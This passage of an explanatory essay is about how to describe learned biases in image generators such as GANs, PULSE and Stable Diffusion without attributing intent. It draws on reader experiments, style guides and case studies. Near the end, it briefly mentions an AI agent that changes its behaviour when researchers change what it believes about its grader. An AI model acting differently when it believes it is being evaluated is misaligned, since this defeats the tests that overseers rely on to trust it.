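| Artist's share of the money or fine | Lower | 5.37 | 0.60 |
| Technologist's share of the money or fine | Higher | 4.38 | 0.49 |

The last column converts the t-statistics to effect sizes, assuming the two groups were equal in size. By the usual conventions, these are small to medium effects. (The published p-value for the AI's responsibility, 0.0004, is evidently a slip, since a t-statistic of 2.59 gives about 0.005 on a one-sided test, which is still significant.) The description shifted the participants' judgements but didn't reverse them. Across both versions, they held the artist more responsible than any other human, followed by the curator.

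An earlier study of 127 participants found a related pattern without varying how the AI was described. Participants whose view of the AI as humanlike was above the median gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, and the rest gave it 3.03.

MIT Sloan's *Study finds that humanizing artificial intelligence impacts credit and blame* (2020) quotes Epstein's warning that anthropomorphizing AI "can reduce and shift the accountability among humans". The experiment is better evidence of a shift than of a reduction, since participants assigned more responsibility to the technologist and less to the artist.

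A more serious problem is that the stories differ in events as well as wording. Alice plans the picture in one story, while in the other SARA plans it and fetches the photographs. A reader who believes the story about SARA has good reason to give Alice less credit, just as we would if a human assistant had done the planning. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agent-like behaviour from the effect of anthropomorphic language.

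### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, came closer to testing the wording alone. They wrote short pitches for pairs of imaginary products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants, and showed them to 954 people. In each pair, one pitch, picked at random, used anthropomorphic language and the other didn't. Their examples of such language included "choose". Participants said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

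When asked about their own use, participants picked the anthropomorphic pitch 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points if we treat every choice as independent, so a large average effect is unlikely.

Some products did show a difference. Participants chose the anthropomorphic pitch 56% of the time for recommender systems. For drones, they chose it only 43% of the time in the first of two studies, but the gap disappeared in the second, which used a different kind of anthropomorphic language.

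The study's design made it hard for wording to matter much. Participants had to pick one product even if they trusted neither, and many said they chose the one that could do less harm, a reason that changing a few verbs is unlikely to outweigh. One participant, for example, preferred an app that dealt with hobbies to one that dealt with money.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts. They edited seven or eight pages of published articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions, keeping the facts as constant as they could. One version had "how they think and make the decisions they do" where the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Of the 815 participants, 718 read one of these texts and 97 read articles warning of disasters caused by AI. Everyone answered questions before and after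 reading.

The researchers compared the two wordings on 13 measures, including who was responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI was good for society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the data for both technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

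The results for language models alone were more mixed. Seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and the measure about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect.

The warnings about disasters did give readers a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can shift some opinions. Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. Those who had read anthropomorphic articles didn't clearly use more anthropomorphic language than those who had read plain ones. This is some evidence against the idea that people pick up such language simply by reading it, at least over a single session.

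### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments may differ because readers respond much more to what they learn about a system than to the verbs used to describe it. SARA did things that ImageBrush did not, and the articles about disasters contained alarming claims. In the other comparisons, the facts stayed roughly the same, and people's answers generally did too.

But the experiments also asked about different things. Epstein and colleagues asked who was responsible for the picture in the story, while Hou and colleagues asked about new situations, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Someone might hold SARA responsible for the ghost without blaming the chatbot for the wrong hours.

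Even the articles about disasters barely changed how responsible people thought the user and developer were, so it is unclear whether these questions could have detected a shift in responsibility like the one from Alice to the technologist. Inie and colleagues asked about trust, and people can blame a product they don't trust.

It isn't clear which of these results applies to "The generator chose to leave people out". An editor could treat "chose" as a matter of style, like the phrases that Hou and colleagues swapped. But the word can also convey information, by implying that the generator had an alternative and probably a reason. Readers who take it that way are in much the same position as the people who read about SARA, except that what they have learned is false.

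None of the three experiments tested this. They included no questions about anything missing from a system's output, or about whether readers thought the system could have produced it. They also didn't follow people through months of headlines, which might have an effect that one afternoon's reading doesn't.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to give two groups of readers the same facts about the church pictures and change only one sentence. One group would read that the generator "chose to leave people out", and the other that it "produces too few people". Both groups would then say whether the generator could have drawn more people, who was responsible for the shortage and how an engineer should fix it. If their answers matched, critics could still object that "chose" is inaccurate, but not that it misleads readers.

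## How to describe a learned bias without attributing intent

Someone who deletes "chose" from "The generator chose to leave people out" still has a finding to report. A careful description of a learned output bias covers five things:

1. Which system made the images, including its version and settings.
2. What the writer is comparing the images with.
3. How somebody measured the difference.
4. How large the difference was, and how uncertain.
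5. What caused it, as far as anybody has established.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) is a good model for the first and third. It names 27 text-to-image systems and gives the exact wording of the prompt and the settings for each system, so readers can repeat the procedure. The researchers requested five images for each combination of 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations, or 1,120 images per system.

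Writers often don't say what they are comparing a GAN's output with, because "biased" sounds complete without it. Suppose women appear in 20% of a university's staff photographs and in 7% of the portraits from a GAN trained on them. The portraits fall 13 percentage points short of the photographs and 43 points short of a population that is half women. Thirty of those 43 points were already missing from the photographs, so a GAN that copied its training data perfectly would still have a 30-point gap. Different people would have to close the two gaps, so it matters which one a writer means.

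The fifth item is the hardest. Each of the usual suspects needs its own comparison:

| Suspected cause | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Train again on different images, with everything else the same |
| Training objective | Train again with a different loss on the same images |
| Capacity | Train a larger network on the same images |
| Sampling setting | Keep the trained generator and change the setting, such as truncation |
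| Operator's filter | Compare the images before and after the filter |

Few studies make even one of these comparisons, so "nobody knows why" will often be the correct entry.

People decide whether to add a filter. Suppose people appear in 10% of the church photographs used for training and 2% of the generated churches, and a company that sells the generated pictures adds a program that discards any picture with a person in it. Customers now see no people. Training accounts for 8 of the 10 missing percentage points and the filter for 2. "The company chose to leave people out" is true of those 2 points, because someone there considered pictures with people, had a reason for excluding them, and could switch the filter off.

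Filters have side effects too. One meant to remove nudity might also remove paintings of Saint Sebastian, and a writer would need more evidence before saying that the company chose to exclude saints. Filters are also hard to recognise from outside. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites audits of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that found stricter moderation of female-specific than male-specific content. That difference could come from a company's rule, training, or both. A reporter who has only the outputs can describe it and ask the company about its rules.

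### Half a century of advice

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized names in programs that he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, McDermott wrote, is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott said the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone can be convinced that it carries out some part of understanding. According to Freire and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has renewed the criticism, arguing that such names still affect people's judgments of how general a system's abilities are.

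McDermott's trick of replacing a suggestive word with a meaningless one works on the church sentence. If we write "The generator G0034s people" and list what researchers know about G0034ing, the list is short. It makes people rarer in the output than in the photographs, and it happens to cars and fences as well. Nothing on the list suggests that the generator had a reason or considered an alternative. Descriptive names are still useful, because a paper about networks called G0034 and G0035 would be hard to read. "Discriminator" is a fair name because engineers can show that the network discriminates.

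Dijkstra (1985), in *On anthropomorphism in science*, describes watching a film of a dividing amoeba with about a hundred other scientists. When the last thread between the two halves broke, the audience sighed with relief, as if the halves had been longing to get away from each other. Dijkstra, a pioneer of computer programming, objected to this way of thinking partly because it explains nothing. In his mock history of physics, stones fall because they want to be at the centre of the earth, and heavy stones want it more. When Galileo finds that heavy stones fall no faster, the answer is that they are also lazier. Saying that a generator avoids people but slips 2% of the time explains about as little, because "slips" is added only to cover the cases that "avoids" doesn't fit.

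Dijkstra's other objection was that we "lose our control over which human connotations we drag into the picture". This seems right about "chose", which implies an alternative and usually a reason, whether the writer wants them or not. But Dijkstra also counted cause and effect as an anthropomorphic idea, because Newton's law equates force with mass times acceleration without making either the cause of the other. This seems too broad, since an engineer who wants more people in the generated images of churches needs to know whether a different loss would produce them, and "cause" is the ordinary word for that relationship.

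More recent advice concerns responsibility as well as accuracy. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to describing systems with words for thinking and feeling. They also object to phrases such as "the model creates realistic video", which put the system "in the driver's seat" and leave out the people who build and use it. They recommend saying what people use a system to do, and what it is "good for" rather than "good at".

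In *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026), Inie, Zukerman and Bender develop the advice and sort anthropomorphizing language into eight categories, including emotion, communication and biological metaphor. Glessmer lists some of their suggested rewrites in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. "The students used ChatGPT" is better than "ChatGPT assisted students" because it presents the students as the ones acting.

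Two of the other suggestions work less well for GANs. One replaces "the model shows bias" with "the model reflects bias". "Reflects" implies that all of the bias comes from the training photographs, but a GAN can make a skew in them much worse. The other replaces "the model consumes data" with "data is used in setting model weights". This no longer describes the model as eating, but it also leaves out the engineers. "Engineers use data to set the model's weights" avoids both problems.

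### In the newsroom

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, added guidance on AI in 2023. According to Meir's summary in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, journalists should avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics and should remember that people with their own biases and aims build them. Under the guidance, journalists should also ask who makes money from a tool and which communities it may harm. These are good questions, and journalists tend to overlook them when they ask what the AI wanted.

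The AP's entry on algorithmic bias is too narrow. It describes the harmful effects of tools that draw on skewed datasets, so a reporter who relied on it might look only at the data. But Huang and colleagues recovered 307 missing kinds of image by changing the loss function, without changing the data.

The AP Stylebook's 58th edition came out in May 2026. According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, it has a new entry on "AI agent", a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution. The AP thus accepts the term, but advises writers to explain what the agent is for.

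*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes what can happen when journalists attribute intent to a chatbot. In January 2026, newspapers were reporting that people had used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of women and girls. Newsweek announced that Grok had apologized, and other outlets reported that xAI was fixing its safeguards. xAI had issued no such statement, and it answered Reuters' request for comment with its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Grok had generated the apology after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology".

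The mistake misled readers into thinking that xAI had admitted a failure and promised to act, when it had done neither. A writer who made the company the subject, as in "xAI did not explain how its safeguards failed", would probably have noticed the error.

### Rewriting the church sentence

"The generator chose to leave people out" has seven words. "The generator produces too few people" has six, so a headline writer loses nothing. Where there is more room, the sentence could become:

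In 10,000 images from a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches, people took up less of the picture than in real photographs. Bau and colleagues measured this with a program that labels objects, and they also found too few cars and fences. Nobody has established the cause.

This description includes the system, the reference, the method and what is known about the cause. It should also include the size of the gap. Mentioning the cars and fences helps keep readers from looking for an explanation specific to people.

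Some obvious alternatives also have problems. "People were left out" makes readers wonder who left them out. "The generator ignored people" suggests that the generator saw people, but it never received a photograph. "The engineers left people out" has a subject that can choose, but it is false if the engineers didn't know about the omission. Accusing them without evidence would be a worse mistake than crediting the generator with a preference, because the accusation can harm them.

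### The droplets in StyleGAN's pictures

In the next case, the researchers understood the mechanism and used the language of intent anyway. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) wanted to remove a blob, like a drop of water, that appeared in most of StyleGAN's pictures. Even when the blob wasn't visible in the picture, it was present in the generator's internal grids of numbers, from the 64-by-64 grids onwards. This was puzzling, because the discriminator should have detected such a regular flaw and training should have removed it.

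Karras and colleagues traced the blob to a step called instance normalization. For each grid, this step subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how widely the numbers spread. If every number in a grid becomes ten times larger, $\sigma$ does too, and the result doesn't change. Normalization therefore destroys information about how strong one grid is compared with another. They suggested that the blob resulted from the generator "intentionally sneaking signal strength information past instance normalization".

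A small example shows how a spike could do this. Take a 64-by-64 grid, which has 4,096 numbers, and let half of them be 1 and half −1. The standard deviation is 1, so normalization changes nothing. Now replace one number with a spike of height $S$. The standard deviation becomes roughly

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{S^2}{4096}},$$

and normalization divides the whole grid by it. With a spike of 128, $\sigma$ is about 2.2 and the other numbers shrink to about 0.45 in size. With a spike of 640, they shrink to about 0.1. Weights that control the height of one spike therefore control the strength of everything else in the grid. The cost is a blob.

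When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization step from the generator, the droplets disappeared completely. But normalization also helps users to mix the styles of different images, so they looked for a replacement. They settled on dividing by a quantity worked out from the weights:

$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $w'$ is a weight after the style has scaled it, the sum runs over the weights that feed one output grid, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula uses the grid's expected strength rather than its actual values, so a spike in the grid no longer changes the divisor or how the rest of the grid is scaled. The droplets vanished with this version as well, and the standard measure of image quality on faces barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.39.

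The removal test is good evidence that normalization causes the droplets. It is weaker evidence that the spikes carry signal strength, since normalization might produce blobs in some other way. According to a footnote in the paper, the droplet is missing in perhaps 0.1% of images, and those images are severely corrupted. This supports the second claim, because we would expect such corruption if the later layers depend on the spike.

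None of this is evidence for "intentionally", because the droplets would disappear in the same tests if gradient descent had arrived at weights that make a spike without any intent. The sentence could read, "We hypothesize that training favours a strong, localized spike because it lets the network control signal strength elsewhere in the grid." Karras and colleagues could also have deleted "intentionally" and changed nothing else. "Sneaking" could stay, because an engineer who reads the rest of the paragraph will take it as a colourful word for getting information past a step that would otherwise destroy it.

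### A white face for Barack Obama

In June 2020, people who put a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a program called PULSE got back a sharp picture of a white man. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, explain how the program works. It searches StyleGAN's latent space for a face that looks like the input when somebody shrinks it, by reducing

$$\lVert DS(G(z)) - I_{LR} \rVert,$$

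where $I_{LR}$ is the pixelated input and $DS$ is the shrinking step. At an enlargement of 32 times, each pixel of the input corresponds to 1,024 pixels of the output, so a great many different faces fit. Menon and colleagues show several that look nothing like each other. The formula has no term for whose face it is. A white stranger and Obama himself can both score close to zero.

Given a pixelated picture of Obama, PULSE generated a new white face that matched the few coarse pixels. "The AI turned Obama white" makes it sound as if PULSE altered his picture. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reported that PULSE's creators confirmed it produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. They thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training photographs but allowed for other factors.

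The artist Mario Klingemann then tried a version of the second-to-last comparison in the table of causes. He kept the same StyleGAN but started the search from different random points, and got more faces that weren't white. So StyleGAN could produce such faces to match those pixels, and the search method affected how often they appeared. A handful of pictures can't show how much of the bias came from the search. Klingemann more or less conceded this when he said that nobody can judge an algorithm from a few samples.

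Reports differed on which system had been trained on the photographs. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* described PULSE as using a set of faces from Flickr for training. PULSE's creators told Vice, for *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*, that PULSE had never been trained on any dataset, but StyleGAN had. Which system was trained determines what an engineer should change. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that even with more diverse training data, the results' accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%.

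The public argument was mostly about cause and harm. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets. LeCun's remark, taken by itself, was about what caused the picture, while Gebru's was about harm and who is responsible for it. Both questions matter, and answering one doesn't settle the other.

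Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the "negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding". This omission can be attributed to PULSE's creators because they could have tried the program on photographs of black people and noticed the results before the public did. It would be a mistake to attribute it to StyleGAN, which had no ability to test the program or notice the results.

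### Engineering professors, real and generated

PULSE's results depended on its search as well as on the GAN, so they weren't a clean test of what a GAN does to its training data. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison in *Imperfect ImaGANation*. They collected 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at American universities and trained two GANs on them, DCGAN and ProGAN (also called Progressive GAN). People recruited online then judged a sample of the photographs and of the generated faces.

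| | Mostly feminine features | Non-white skin |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20% | 24% |
| DCGAN | 6.67% | 1.33% |
| ProGAN | No clear loss | 11.33% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 50 photographs and 150 faces from each GAN. With so few photographs, DCGAN's shortfall in feminine faces, measured at 13 points, could be anywhere from about 2 to 25. Its shortfall in non-white faces is much more certain. For ProGAN's non-white faces, Jain and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.001, but samples of these sizes would give about 0.014. The drop is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

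"AI portraits of engineers show fewer women than the photos it trained on" is a better headline for this result than "The AI thinks engineers are white men", though strictly the raters judged features and not anyone's sex. Jain and colleagues attribute the loss to mode collapse, which is a reasonable explanation, but they didn't test it against the others. They also report that Snapchat's "My Twin" lens lightened the skin of women of colour, but say that they had not studied this comprehensively. They only presumed that the lens used a GAN, so a careful description would say "Snapchat's lens" rather than "a GAN".

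### Measuring current image generators

Most current image generators aren't GANs, but the same five items apply. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images, 100 for each of 20 occupations from each of four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of them. Compared with American labour statistics, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. Even in occupations that have historically employed mostly women, 57.6% of the images showed men. The skew didn't shrink steadily from one generation to the next, since SDXL was more skewed than both the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

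That description gives the system, the reference, the method and the size of the bias, but leaves its cause open, partly because of the reference. Labour statistics are the right comparison for checking whether the pictures misrepresent the workforce, but they can't show whether training copied a skew from its images or added to it, because those images weren't a random sample of American workers.

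The wording of the prompt also matters. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney showed a man in 82.1% of images when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead. Neither kind of prompt mentioned gender. There was only one image per prompt, 134 in all, so the exact gap is uncertain. The statement "Midjourney draws men 74% of the time" averages the two figures and would be true only of this mixture of prompts.

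Users can sometimes get different results by changing the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that controlled prompts made the people in images from Gemini Imagen 4.0 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo much more diverse but had little effect on DALL·E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, which made its images uniform in a new way. Saying that DALL·E 3 "refused" and Grok "tried too hard" would not help an engineer understand these results.

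### What careful wording can get wrong

Saying that an image generator "chose" what to leave out is false, which is reason enough to avoid it. Downes (2026) asks whether such wording matters. We use human language about pets, appliances and the weather, and he doubts that we are making claims about what these things are. He also considers replacing "good at" with "good for" a small change. His objection is fair, and the experiments on readers mostly support it, since changing the wording alone had little effect. But everyone knows that the weather has no intentions, while many people know less about image generators.

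"Learned" has a technical meaning for GANs, but a purist might object to it, as well as to "attention" and "bias". A passage quoted by Willison (2024) lists all three among the words that only make sense to us because they are "hallmarks of being human". That may be where the words came from, but their origin doesn't determine what they mean now. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that she still prefers "trained" to "learn". "Trained" has the advantage of implying that somebody did the training.

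The passive voice can undo that advantage. Hou and colleagues gave a language model rules for detecting anthropomorphic wording. The rules sensibly allow an AI system to be the subject of a sentence, but they count "AI creates content" as anthropomorphic and "AI is used to create content" as less so. Neither sentence mentions the people using the AI. If the aim is to include them, "Advertisers use AI to create content" is better than both.

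Careful language can also hide what a system can do. Nobody used PULSE to turn Obama white, so a description of what people used it for would have left out the one result that made the news. Describing what a model is "good for" doesn't help with dangerous abilities either, because a company needs to know whether its model can break into a computer before anyone uses it for that. PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules for X, AI* tells writers that AI has no intentions and that they shouldn't write as if it did. That is correct for the church generator, but applied without exception, the rule would stop a reporter from describing the most important finding about an agent that changes its behaviour when researchers change what it believes about its grader.

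### Which verbs need evidence

Verbs such as "produces", "outputs" and "omits" are harmless, even with a machine as the subject. A printer produces pages, and nobody supposes that it meant to. Other verbs commit the writer to more:

| Verb | What it claims about a generator | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "learned" | Training changed the weights and so the output | Comparison before and after training |
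| "underproduces" | Something is rarer than in a stated reference | Counts from both |
| "can't draw" | No input gives the object | A thorough search, such as layer inversion |
| "represents" | An internal state stands for the object | Units that track it and help to produce it |
| "suppresses" | A signal for the object arises and something cancels it | Finding the signal and switching off what cancels it |
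| "tries to", "wants" | An aim explains what it does in varied circumstances | Changed circumstances, and behaviour that adapts |
| "chose", "intentionally" | It weighed alternatives under an aim | All of the evidence for an aim, and signs of the weighing |

"Ignores" is harder to classify. Li and Malik use it for training examples that have no effect on what a model produces, and that meaning is clear enough in a technical paper. Bender and Inie object that only something that could pay attention can ignore anything. They are probably right about newspapers, where "leaves out" can be used instead without implying that the model could pay attention.

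How readers understand "prefers" depends on what follows it. Karras and colleagues write that some generators have a "strong location preference" for details such as teeth, and then describe what they saw. The teeth should have moved smoothly across the picture, but they stayed in place and then jumped to a new position. After that description, "preference" can only mean that teeth appear in some places more than others. A report that the church generator "prefers empty churches", with no numbers after it, leaves readers to decide for themselves what "prefers" means.
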